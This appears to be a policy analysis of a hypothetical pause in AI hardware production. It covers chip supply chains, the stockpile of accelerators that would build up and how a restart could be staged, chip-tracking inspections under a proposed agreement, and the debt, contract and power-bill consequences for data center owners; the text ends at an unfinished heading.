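Chip factories print circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and cut the wafers into chips called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply the logic chips with data. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin wiring layer, in a packaging process called CoWoS. Server makers put the finished accelerators on boards and into racks.

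Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest US designers.

| Component | Weeks before the finished accelerator's sale | Output | Share used by the four designers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 8 to 14 | About 1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025 | About 12 percent |
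| HBM | 8 to 16 | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Over 90 percent |
| CoWoS packaging | 6 to 10 | 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 | Over 90 percent |

Memory is in the shortest supply of the three. All three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

For finished chips, Epoch AI puts cumulative sales at the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, with about 16 million in operation. The gap assumes that a new chip takes a quarter to go into service. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI finds. On that trend, cumulative sales reach

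20 million × 2.5 = 50 million

by the end of 2026, including about 10 million in the last quarter. About 40 million would be in operation.

Other figures suggest that this estimate is reasonable or a little low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. If total sales followed the same trend, that would be about a quarter of them. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest sites had 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of 44 million. However, the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

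### Why a chip factory is hard to stop

Most of a chip factory's cost is in machines the owner has already bought, so idling them saves little. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Idle lines would also lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said that higher use of its capacity had helped raise that margin to 67.7 percent.

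A stop would also leave work unfinished. Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 had cost $21.4 billion to make or buy, including $8.8 billion of partly finished products, according to Epoch AI. A wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, and an abrupt halt can ruin it because some steps have to follow one another within hours. If governments banned only starting new wafers and let factories finish the rest, accelerators would keep coming for about five months, adding about 18 million H100-equivalents at the current rate.

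They could prevent most of that by halting work just before packaging. A logic die can't work as an accelerator without its memory, and chipmakers already know how to store dies for long periods. Only the chips already in packaging would reach customers, about 6 million H100-equivalents if that stage takes eight weeks. Halting there would also spare production of phone and PC chips, which share TSMC's logic lines but make little use of CoWoS packaging.

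Major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In a long shutdown, they would want their money back or their memory delivered. Experienced process engineers would find other jobs, and a factory that reopened without them would probably ruin more wafers at first. Even with a full staff, the first new accelerators would reach customers about five months after production resumed.

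### Four policies for the factories

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a worldwide halt to chip production feasible because only a few companies make the essential parts and machines. Taiwan would probably lose the most. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 68 percent of its revenue from high-performance computing and 21 percent from smartphones (郑 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高*). A halt would therefore put up to $32 billion a quarter at risk, though the high-performance computing category also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers. In South Korea, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) already made up 40 percent of SK Hynix's revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in late 2024.

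Investors in both countries would react well before the first production line stopped. Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell sharply in October 2026 amid talk of slowing AI development and worries about funding and interest rates, as 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*. On the same day, TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

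**Capping production at replacement** would mean making about 6 million H100-equivalents a year, or 15 percent of the current 40 million, if 50 million stay in service and each lasts eight years. The early need would be much smaller, because most of the stock is new. TSMC and the memory makers would lose nearly as much revenue as in a full stop. But each company could keep a line running and retain its best engineers, so production could recover faster.

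Under a **sealed stockpile**, factories would run normally and send the chips to bonded storage. Taiwan and South Korea would keep their exports, but someone would have to buy chips that could not be used. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, when the industry added about 12 million H100-equivalents. At the same cost per H100-equivalent, a year's output now would require about $170 billion of components, excluding profit and server parts.

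Nvidia has held a smaller stockpile of this kind. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers once exports were approved. Nvidia could expect to sell those within months, but the owner of a two-year stockpile would have to sell it after the idled machines had restarted, when customers might need few new chips. Stockpiling could therefore postpone the chipmakers' slump until after the pause.

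**Chipmakers could switch lines to other chips.** HBM is stacked DRAM, so memory makers could switch much of their wafer production to memory for phones and PCs. TSMC could make more phone and PC processors, but its CoWoS packaging lines have few customers outside AI. TSMC would need more than four times its current smartphone revenue to replace all of its high-performance computing revenue with smartphone work, and prices would fall long before it reached that level. South Korea might adapt more easily than Taiwan because computer makers can use ordinary memory from any large supplier, while each logic chip needs its own design and buyer.

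Any of these policies except stockpiling would give buyers a reason to order early. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new US export controls closed off that market. If governments announced a production limit months ahead, they could expect a similar surge in orders for finished accelerators.

### Article VI of the Scher agreement

The Scher agreement would let chip factories keep running under supervision. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Factories that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips until the coalition's technical body accepted their monitoring. Inspectors would keep supervising a closed factory, or one being converted, until the conversion was complete.

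Paragraph 7 allows the agreement's Executive Council, which the United States and China would lead, to limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The limit would let owners replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. It is meant to prevent a government from building up hardware for a breakout. The draft doesn't specify a number, and the council could decide not to set a limit.

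Article VI treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but each sale of equipment would need the whole council's consent. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory could supply a government for many years after that government left the agreement. Sales of either to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused. Article VIII restricts work on better AI chips and better ways to make them, so the permitted factories would keep producing roughly the same designs.

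This kind of inspection is practical because most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process that probably runs in only two or three plants. Inspectors can recognize the chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialized arithmetic circuits. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, where inspectors could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, vehicles as they left.

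Scher and colleagues also considered banning chip production. They preferred monitoring because new chips could do useful permitted work, and a ban would still require inspectors to check the factories. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track production but only two would limit it.

### How many chips would be waiting?

The stock of accelerators at restart is

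*S* = *S₀* + *P* × *t* − *R*,

where *S₀* is the stock when the pause begins, *P* is annual production, *t* is the length of the pause in years and *R* is the number of chips retired. For a pause beginning at the end of 2026, *S₀* is about 50 million H100-equivalents and *P* is 40 million if output stays at its latest rate.

Retirements make little difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves them out because recent sales are so much larger than old ones. Even if owners scrapped every chip more than five years old at restart, *R* would be under 1 million after one year and about 3 million after two. With steady production, the stock would be:

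- after one year, 50 + 40 × 1 − 0.5 ≈ 90 million;
- after two years, 50 + 40 × 2 − 3 = 127 million.

The next table compares this with other production policies. Its third row assumes that designs stay the same but packaging capacity keeps growing by 43 percent a year, as expected in 2026. The last column compares the stock after a two-year pause with the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year. For example, the world would have reached a stock of 127 million in about one year without a pause, so a two-year pause that ends with that stock delays hardware growth by only about one year.

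| Production during the pause | Stock after one year | Stock after two years | Delay that survives a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 50 million | 47 million | Two years |
| Capped at replacement | 50 million | 50 million | Two years |
| Same designs, growing capacity | 98 million | 164 million | Eight months |
| Steady at the latest rate | 90 million | 127 million | One year |
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | 125 million | 310 million | None |

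If factories kept increasing production at the pre-pause rate, the pause would delay the use of the hardware but not reduce how much existed when the pause ended. If factories stopped starting new wafers but finished those already in production, there would be about 65 million after two years, and the delay would be more than three months shorter.

### Power and buildings limit the jump

A stored chip adds no computing capacity until it is in a building with power and cooling. The reference campus draws up to 120 MW for about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.14 kW each. About 40 million H100-equivalents would already have a place in a data center when the pause began. With steady production, another 50 million would need space and 57 GW of power after one year, and 87 million would need space and about 100 GW after two.

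Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes an International Energy Agency report in which electricity supply is barely keeping up with AI data centers. The article counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If all of that were new capacity and every site were ready at restart, it would hold

50 GW ÷ 1.14 kW ≈ 44 million H100-equivalents.

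The world could then run at most about 84 million, whether the pause had lasted one year or two. Most chips made in the second year would stay in storage, except where owners used them to replace older chips that do less work per kilowatt. The limit could be lower, since some of the 93 sites are probably already running and owners without revenue might stop building. A government could raise the limit by paying for construction to continue.

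Installation would also take time. If the earlier trend holds, workers will be bringing about 8 million H100-equivalents into service per quarter at the end of 2026. At that pace, installing 44 million would take nearly a year and a half, and the same crews would also be restarting old machines. Owners could avoid much of this delay by installing new racks during the pause, so the delay would depend on where the rules allow new chips to be kept as well as on how many chips factories make.

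### Would an overhang make the restart dangerous?

Critics of a pause argue that adding hardware gradually is safer than adding it all at once. Developers normally train somewhat larger models every few months and can notice a new problem before the next increase. After a pause, they could skip several of those steps. They could also run far more AI agents on research, which might speed up progress further. Every company would restart at the same time, with an incentive to use the hardware before its rivals did.

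A 90 percent cut would leave 4 million of 40 million H100-equivalents running. Switching the old machines back on at restart would raise computing power tenfold, and filling every projected site with new chips would raise it to 84 million H100-equivalents, 21 times the level during the pause. Computing power normally grows 2.5-fold a year, so a 21-fold increase would take more than three years. A cut in hardware alone would not stop researchers from improving their methods on the remaining machines, and any improvements would add to the effect of the restart.

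Capping chip production would help less than the size of the stockpile suggests, because it would remove the last doubling but leave the tenfold increase from existing machines. A cap is more useful against a government that secretly prepares to break the agreement, because it limits how much hardware that government could seize.

Staged release also deals with the old machines. Authorities could let the number running double every quarter, from 4 million to 8, 16 and 32 million, and reach the original 40 million after a year. They could delay the next stage if tests of new models revealed a serious problem. Seals allow this because inspectors can open one site at a time, and so do Petrie's licenses for individual chips, but Buterin's single signature for all devices does not. The shortage of restart crews would slow the restart anyway, but it would favor rich owners and warm sites regardless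 of the order governments had chosen.

Restarting in stages would cost owners money. If the reference campus were in the last group, its owner would owe another $192 million in interest while it waited, and would press for an earlier place. Governments would also have to agree on which countries' machines came back first. A schedule written before the pause would be easier to defend than one negotiated while everybody was losing money.

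Supporters of a pause can also accept some jump in computing power at restart in return for the time gained. If the danger comes mainly from the total amount of computing power, a two-year pause would leave the world about a year behind the old trend even if factories kept up steady production. If the danger comes from sudden change, the restart could be worse than uninterrupted growth unless governments staged it. Much would depend on how people used the two years. Petrie estimates that firmware locks would take one year to deploy, including on chips already sold, which suggests that a two-year pause could be long enough to prepare the controls for a staged restart if work on them started at once.

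## Who must still be paid while the machines earn nothing?

Owners of AI hardware took out loans and signed leases expecting the machines to earn money every month. A pause would stop most of that income but not the holding cost, which is what an owner must keep paying while a site earns nothing. It includes interest, leases, minimum power bills, staff, upkeep and insurance. Whether an owner can afford it depends mainly on how it financed the site and on whether its customers still have to pay.

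### How owners paid for the hardware

Hyperscalers long paid for data centers out of their own cash. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet passed $400 billion in 2025, and expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, more than their operations bring in. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that hyperscalers raise about half of the money for AI infrastructure in credit markets, and warns that the debt could outlast the chips. When a hyperscaler sells ordinary bonds, the whole company owes the money. Google could therefore repay its bonds from advertising revenue even with every accelerator switched off. Its shareholders would bear the loss, and its bondholders would lose money only if Google failed.

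Some companies instead set up a special-purpose company to own one project and borrow against it, as Meta did for Hyperion, its campus in Louisiana. According to Princeton, the investment firm Blue Owl paid $2.5 billion for 80 percent of the special-purpose company, which then issued $27.3 billion of debt. About 90 percent of the capital is borrowed. Meta could have borrowed in its own name at an interest rate about 1.2 percentage points lower, but then the debt would have appeared on its balance sheet.

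According to Columbia Business School, Meta has signed five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, and can leave early. If it does, the campus goes up for sale and Meta owes a guaranteed minimum value. Meta also bears the cost of construction delays. The bondholders therefore depend more on Meta's finances than on the machines. One of them, the fund manager PIMCO, bought nearly $18 billion of the debt.

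For Anthropic's leased racks, the guarantor is the chip company Broadcom. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Chicago Booth. According to Epoch AI, that company owes $30 billion to senior lenders, who are repaid first, and $4.5 billion to junior lenders, who earn 8.5 percent for taking more risk. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then cover what the senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

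If the racks sold for only $10 billion because nobody was allowed to use them, the senior lenders would receive that $10 billion and another $20 billion from Broadcom, and the junior lenders would receive nothing. Broadcom would bear most of the loss, even though it neither owned nor rented the racks.

Neoclouds, which are specialist computing companies, rely more on loans secured on their accelerators. Chicago Booth puts this borrowing at about $35 billion, secured on GPUs and other assets. With no advertising revenue to count on, the lenders depend on payments from the neocloud's customers and, if those stop, on the value of the chips.

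Much of the riskier money comes from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than from banks or the public bond market. According to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the US Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of data center developers' debt. Some of the losses from a pause could therefore reach people with savings in those funds.

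### Why the totals can't be added

*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, finds that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements pay for a rising share of AI infrastructure. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England published estimates of the amounts. The Bank of England's figures in the table come from Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

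| Amount | What it measures | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Over $680 billion | New debt for advanced computing in 2026, through October | Federal Reserve |
| Over $1.1 trillion | Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | Federal Reserve |
| About $800 billion | All balance-sheet debt of seven large technology companies | Federal Reserve |
| Over $3 trillion | The same seven companies' future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees | Federal Reserve |
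| Close to $1 trillion | Large US banks' exposure to technology companies, developers, private credit funds and utilities | Federal Reserve |
| Over $305 billion | AI-related bonds that hyperscalers are expected to issue in 2026 | Bank of England |
| Over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments | Bank of England |

These figures overlap. A hyperscaler might promise to pay $1.2 billion a year for five years to use the reference campus, and the owner might borrow $2.4 billion against that promise, half of it from banks. The deal would create a $6 billion commitment, $2.4 billion of debt and $1.2 billion of bank exposure, which add up to $9.6 billion for a campus that cost $4 billion. The figures are also incomplete. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve's $680 billion excludes some private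 placements.

The $3 trillion is a maximum, and it counts payments due decades from now at full value. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the total from company filings and found $1.14 trillion of leases that haven't started, $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts, and $115 billion of guarantees for other companies. In August, Nvidia added a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if certain tenants became insolvent or failed to pay, which a pause could easily cause.

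### Following one dollar to a lender

In July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI pays CoreWeave for computing with money from users and investors, and CoreWeave uses part of that income to repay its lenders. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the filed text of a later $3.1 billion loan, shows how such repayments work.

The borrower in that agreement is a CoreWeave subsidiary that holds the customer contracts. Customers pay into its bank accounts, and the lenders have a claim on those accounts and on its equipment. At the reference campus, about 20 cents of each dollar would go to running costs, leaving 80 cents of operating income.

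Lenders compare that income with the interest and principal due. The result is the debt service coverage ratio. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), an August 2026 loan requires a ratio of at least 1.35. At that minimum, the lenders receive

80 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 59 cents

of the original dollar. The other 21 cents can go to the parent company, provided that the subsidiary has met its other obligations and its reserve account is full.

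A pause would interrupt these payments in two places. OpenAI would lose revenue from its users, and the subsidiary would have no computing to sell to OpenAI.

### Would a government order excuse payment?

Many large computing contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays a minimum whether or not it uses the service. This protects the supplier when demand falls, but normally only if the service is available. During a pause, the customer could argue that it owes nothing because the supplier had no service to provide. For the same reason, Nvidia's 2025 agreement to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, a $6.3 billion deal that Chicago Booth describes, might not help CoreWeave.

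An equipment lease can be stricter, because under US commercial law a business that leases through a financing company generally has to keep paying once it has accepted the equipment, even if the equipment stops working. Anthropic might therefore owe rent on sealed racks, while a customer that buys computing by the hour might owe nothing.

Most contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when a listed event outside its control prevents it from performing. The list often includes government orders. But many of these clauses do not excuse payments, and some let either side end the contract if the event lasts for several months. A pause of one or two years could outlast that limit and leave the owner without a customer when it restarts.

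Courts applied such clauses during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *In re Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020), the state had closed a restaurant's dining room, and the lease's force majeure clause covered government orders. An Illinois bankruptcy court excused part of the rent but held the restaurant responsible for at least a quarter of it, because the restaurant could still use its kitchen, about a quarter of the space, for takeout. In *Gap Inc. v. Ponte Gadea New York* (2021), a federal court refused to excuse Gap's rent on a Manhattan property. Under the Illinois approach, a customer with 10 percent of its racks still running might owe about 10 percent of the usual price.

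A change-of-law clause determines who pays when new rules raise costs. CoreWeave's credit agreement defines a change in law broadly enough to include a new treaty. But loan agreements normally use that term to let lenders recover their own higher costs, so the clause would probably not excuse CoreWeave from repaying.

The same agreement defines a "casualty event" as anything that makes equipment unfit for its intended use "for any reason whatsoever". A lawyer could argue that this covers a sealed rack. Lenders usually have first claim on insurance money after such an event, and might also claim any government compensation.

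A neocloud could therefore lose its customers' payments and still owe its lenders in full. A pause law could prevent this by suspending both sets of payments, though lenders would then bear more of the cost.

### What lenders demand

CoreWeave's three chip-backed loans from 2026 show how much the terms vary. The margin in the table is the interest the borrower pays on top of SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans.

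| | March | May | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum loan | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Margin over SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Can lenders pursue the parent company? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Customer contracts | Meta, at least $19 billion | At least two customers, names withheld | About three years on average |

The March loan, covered in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), was cheap because Meta's credit is strong. CoreWeave announced that rating agencies had rated it investment grade. The August loan is below investment grade. It lasts about five years, according to Kirkland (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave, while the contracts behind it average three. Earlier loans of this type ended no later than their customer contracts did. If a two-year pause used up most of a three-year contract, the August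 lenders would have to rely on whatever CoreWeave could earn from new customers afterward.

The coverage test would raise the alarm quickly. The May agreement measures income over the previous three months. A borrower that normally earned twice its debt payments would fall to

2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33

after one month without income, already below the 1.35 that the August loan requires. Boardroom Alpha reproduces an amendment to another loan that also tracks how much the borrower has billed and collected under its customer contract, and an idle site would soon have little to bill.

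The owner couldn't raise cash by selling its machines, either. Cape Fear Advisors found that credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other AI infrastructure companies, IREN and Nscale, exclude GPU servers from the usual permission to sell equipment in the ordinary course of business. CoreWeave's May agreement also counts leasing and licensing as disposals. Under that agreement, lenders released money only for equipment delivered to or near one of several named data centers. An owner would need its lenders' consent, or a law that overrode the contract, before moving racks to bonded storage.

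### Credit was already tightening

Weaker AI borrowers found it harder to borrow in the second half of 2026. The interest margin CoreWeave paid on new loans rose by a full percentage point between May and August, although the August loan was also backed by shorter customer contracts. 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's November finding that prices had fallen for business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses. Funds were still limiting withdrawals as more money left than came in. The extra interest that investors demanded had risen slightly for high-yield borrowers and hardly changed for investment-grade companies.

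Major central banks were also tightening policy, and long-term bond yields had risen considerably, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, 87 percent of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in the spring, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). They worried about uncertain returns on large investments and a fall in AI shares. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value, though prices partly recovered.

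Money for AI infrastructure was still available in August, when Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to raise $500 billion (Fortune, 2026). But an owner whose loan matured during a pause would have to refinance it without revenue, probably at a higher rate. Each additional percentage point would cost the reference campus $24 million a year.

### The reference campus without revenue

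The reference campus has $2.4 billion of debt. For this example, $1.5 billion of it is a new loan on the computing hardware, which the owner repays in equal monthly installments over five years. The other $0.9 billion is a loan on the buildings, with only interest due during the pause. At 8 percent a year, the monthly payment on the hardware loan is

$1.5 billion × (0.08 ÷ 12) ÷ [1 − (1 + 0.08 ÷ 12)^−60] ≈ $30.4 million.

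Interest on the building loan adds $6 million a month. The table includes the earlier estimate for cold-idle upkeep but leaves out minimum power bills and restart costs.

| Due with no revenue | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $183 million | $345 million |
| Principal | $254 million | $529 million |
| Staff, upkeep and electricity | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total | $457 million | $914 million |
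| Total if lenders accept interest only | $212 million | $424 million |

The interest-only total uses the full $192 million of yearly interest because the debt no longer shrinks. Actual bills could be higher. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 200 MW in total costs $8.2 billion, or about $49 million per megawatt of computing load. At that price, a site of this size would cost $4.9 billion instead of $4 billion, and its debt payments would rise in proportion.

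Lenders often require a reserve account that covers several months of payments. The next table shows when this reserve would run out if the owner had no other cash.

| Reserve at the start | Full payments | Interest only |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, $109 million | Month 3 | Month 7 |
| Six months, $218 million | Month 6 | Month 13 |
| Twelve months, $437 million | Month 12 | Month 25 |

Even a twelve-month reserve with interest-only payments would be a close call in a two-year pause. A campus with drained cooling loops would need about 14 weeks after the pause to restart fully, so the reserve would run out before most of its racks were earning again.

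### A hyperscaler and a neocloud

A hyperscaler with twenty such campuses, financed on the same terms, would owe about $9 billion a year. That is less than 5 percent of the roughly $200 billion that Amazon planned to invest in 2026. A pause would let the company postpone much of its new investment, so it might have more cash available than before. It couldn't cancel everything, though. Cape Fear Advisors counts $329 billion of Microsoft leases that haven't started and $707 billion of Alphabet contracts for supplies, energy and content.

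CoreWeave has much less room to absorb lost revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it had $2.58 billion of revenue and $640 million of net interest expense, according to CoreWeave (2026). That interest came to about $7 million a day, or about a quarter of revenue. The company lost $626 million in the quarter. Its operating expenses already slightly exceeded revenue, though they include depreciation, which is not a cash payment.

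The company also had a $104 billion backlog of signed contracts. But its two largest customers provided 62 percent of its second-quarter revenue, so its survival in a pause could depend on how a judge interpreted its contracts with them. The cost of idling the same 100 MW campus could therefore be manageable for one owner but bankrupt another.

### Default, standstill and bankruptcy

Lenders can't take the machines as soon as a borrower misses a payment. Borrowers usually get a short grace period, and CoreWeave's agreement lets shareholders cure some breaches by putting in new money. After that, lenders can demand the whole loan at once. If they did so in the second year of the May agreement, CoreWeave would also owe a 2 percent premium, or $62 million on the full $3.1 billion. A default on one loan often allows other lenders to demand repayment too. Because CoreWeave guarantees the May loan,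 trouble at the subsidiary could quickly spread to the parent.

Lenders might prefer a standstill, in which they agree not to enforce their rights for a fixed time. If the reference campus paid nothing for two years and the interest were added to the debt, it would owe $2.8 billion. Based on the earlier rental estimates, the campus would be worth about $3.4 billion at restart if better chips had kept arriving, or $4.8 billion if hardware progress had stopped. The lenders as a group should recover their money in either case, so they have good reason to wait.

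Lenders with only the hardware as collateral would have less protection. They would be owed $1.76 billion on machines worth about $1.87 billion if hardware progress had continued. A 6 percent fall in the machines' expected income would wipe out that margin. Private credit funds facing withdrawals might also need cash before the two years were up.

Governments could impose a standstill on debt payments if lenders refused to grant one. In 2020, the US CARES Act let homeowners with federally backed mortgages postpone payments for up to a year. A similar law for data centers could keep many owners out of bankruptcy, but lenders have their own bills to pay. Life insurers that lent to data centers, for example, would still have to pay their policyholders.

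If negotiations failed, an American owner could file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. Its managers would normally stay in charge while a court stopped lenders from seizing property. The court would also have to protect secured lenders against a fall in the value of their collateral, which is difficult when that collateral is aging chips and the owner has no income. If the owner couldn't offer cash or other security, the court might let the lenders take the hardware.

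The lenders may be able to do so without moving the machines. Under the May agreement, they hold a claim on all the shares of CoreWeave's borrowing subsidiary, as well as on its equipment, so after a default they could take over or sell the subsidiary itself. In Chapter 11, they would first need the court's permission.

The machines would stay sealed through a bankruptcy or sale. US bankruptcy law generally lets governments keep enforcing public safety rules, so a new owner could not run the machines until the pause ended. The Scher agreement would still require notice and the technical body's approval before they were moved. The US government could also block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds.

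If an insolvent owner stopped paying for upkeep in the meantime, the lenders would probably pay the $20 million a year themselves, because it is less than 1 percent of what they are owed. The hardware lenders and the building lenders would first have to agree on how to split the bill.

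## What happens to power contracts and the grid?

An idle campus also owes money to its electric utility, even though it uses almost no power. The utility built lines and substations to serve it and may have arranged for new power plants. Many newer contracts require large data centers to pay for most of that capacity whether or not they use it. Losing so much demand suddenly could also disturb the grid, so a shutdown order needs to set a deadline and limit how quickly data centers cut their power use.

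### How a data center buys power

Most data centers buy electricity under a tariff, a public price list that a regulator approves. It includes an energy charge for each kilowatt-hour used and a demand charge based on the customer's highest draw during the month. The demand charge pays for the equipment needed to meet that draw. Switching off the machines ends nearly all the energy charge, but a minimum-payment rule can require the customer to keep paying the demand charge.

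An owner can also sign a power purchase agreement, a promise to buy a generator's output at a set price for many years. In 2024 Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation Energy to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (Long and Behr, *What to know about Trump’s AI deal*, 2026). An owner that idles its machines still has to pay for the power but can usually resell it, at a loss if the market price is below the contract price.

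The grid connection costs extra. The utility AEP Ohio charges $100,000 to study a request for 100 MW or more, according to its *Data Center Tariff*. A customer that then cancels, or delays by more than 12 months, must reimburse the utility for everything it spent on the buildout.

Some owners build a gas plant on site because the grid can't serve them soon enough. At an assumed $2,000 per kilowatt, a 120 MW plant costs $240 million. If the owner borrows 60 percent of that at 8 percent, interest comes to $11.5 million a year. The owner may also have reserved space in a gas pipeline. During a pause, the plant could sell power to the grid, but only if it has permission to export.

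### Paying for 85 percent

AEP Ohio's tariff took effect in July 2025 and applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more. Existing sites are exempt for now. A large customer pays the demand charge on at least 85 percent of its contract capacity. The contract lasts eight years after a ramp-up period of up to four years.

The customer can't leave the contract until five years after the ramp-up, and must then pay an exit fee equal to 36 months of minimum charges. It must also post collateral equal to half the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and more than ten times the collateral amount in cash. Hyperscalers can generally meet both conditions, but neoclouds often can't.

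The minimum payment is due "regardless of the customer choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service". An owner could argue that shutting down under a government order wasn't its choice. The utility would answer that it was still ready to deliver the power. Contracts often don't excuse payments even when a government order excuses other duties.

Other states have adopted or proposed similar terms. In November 2025, Virginia's regulator approved 14-year contracts for new Dominion Energy customers of 25 MW or more. From 2027, these customers must pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted grid capacity and 60 percent of their contracted generation. Under a proposed Texas rule, described in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, a customer would get its full security deposit back only after running at its contracted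 peak for five years. A pause in year four could restart the five-year count unless regulators made an exception.

### The pledge to the White House

On 4 March 2026, seven companies promised to pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use the electricity or not", according to the *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (Trump, 2026). The companies were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon (Long and Behr). The pledge's wording makes no exception for data centers that a government orders to shut down.

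However, the pledge isn't binding. The White House has no formal way to enforce it but expects companies to comply because they need government approvals for future projects. That incentive would weaken if a pause stopped new projects. CoreWeave and other neoclouds didn't sign, so their utilities would have to rely on contracts and collateral.

### The reference campus's bill

The reference campus draws up to 120 MW. Suppose that it pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for energy and $15 per kilowatt per month for demand, which together come to about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour at full load. The 85 percent rule sets its minimum at 102 MW:

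102,000 kW × $15 × 12 ≈ $18.4 million a year.

| | Running | Warm idle | Cold idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | 120 MW | 30 MW | 1 MW |
| Demand charge | $21.6 million | $18.4 million | $18.4 million |
| Energy charge | $52.6 million | $13.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Total per year | $74.2 million | $31.5 million | $18.8 million |
| Total without a minimum | $74.2 million | $18.5 million | $0.6 million |

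The minimum nearly doubles a cold campus's yearly running costs, from $20 million to $38 million, which is still small compared with its debt payments.

The minimum also reduces the extra cost of warm idle over cold idle from $37 million a year to about $32 million. For a two-year pause, warm idle then pays for itself if cold storage would ruin at least 1.5 percent more of the hardware, down from about 2 percent.

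Even an owner with the right to leave the contract would have little reason to, because the exit fee is $55 million, while two years of minimum payments cost $37 million and keep the connection. The collateral could be a bigger problem for a neocloud. It comes to roughly $100 million with a four-year ramp-up, and the utility could claim it if the owner stopped paying.

The owner could also lose money on a fixed-price power agreement. If it had agreed to buy 120 MW around the clock at $50 per megawatt-hour and could resell the power for only $35, it would lose about $16 million a year. A pause would probably push market prices down, so many owners would face such losses at the same time.

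### The Virginia events

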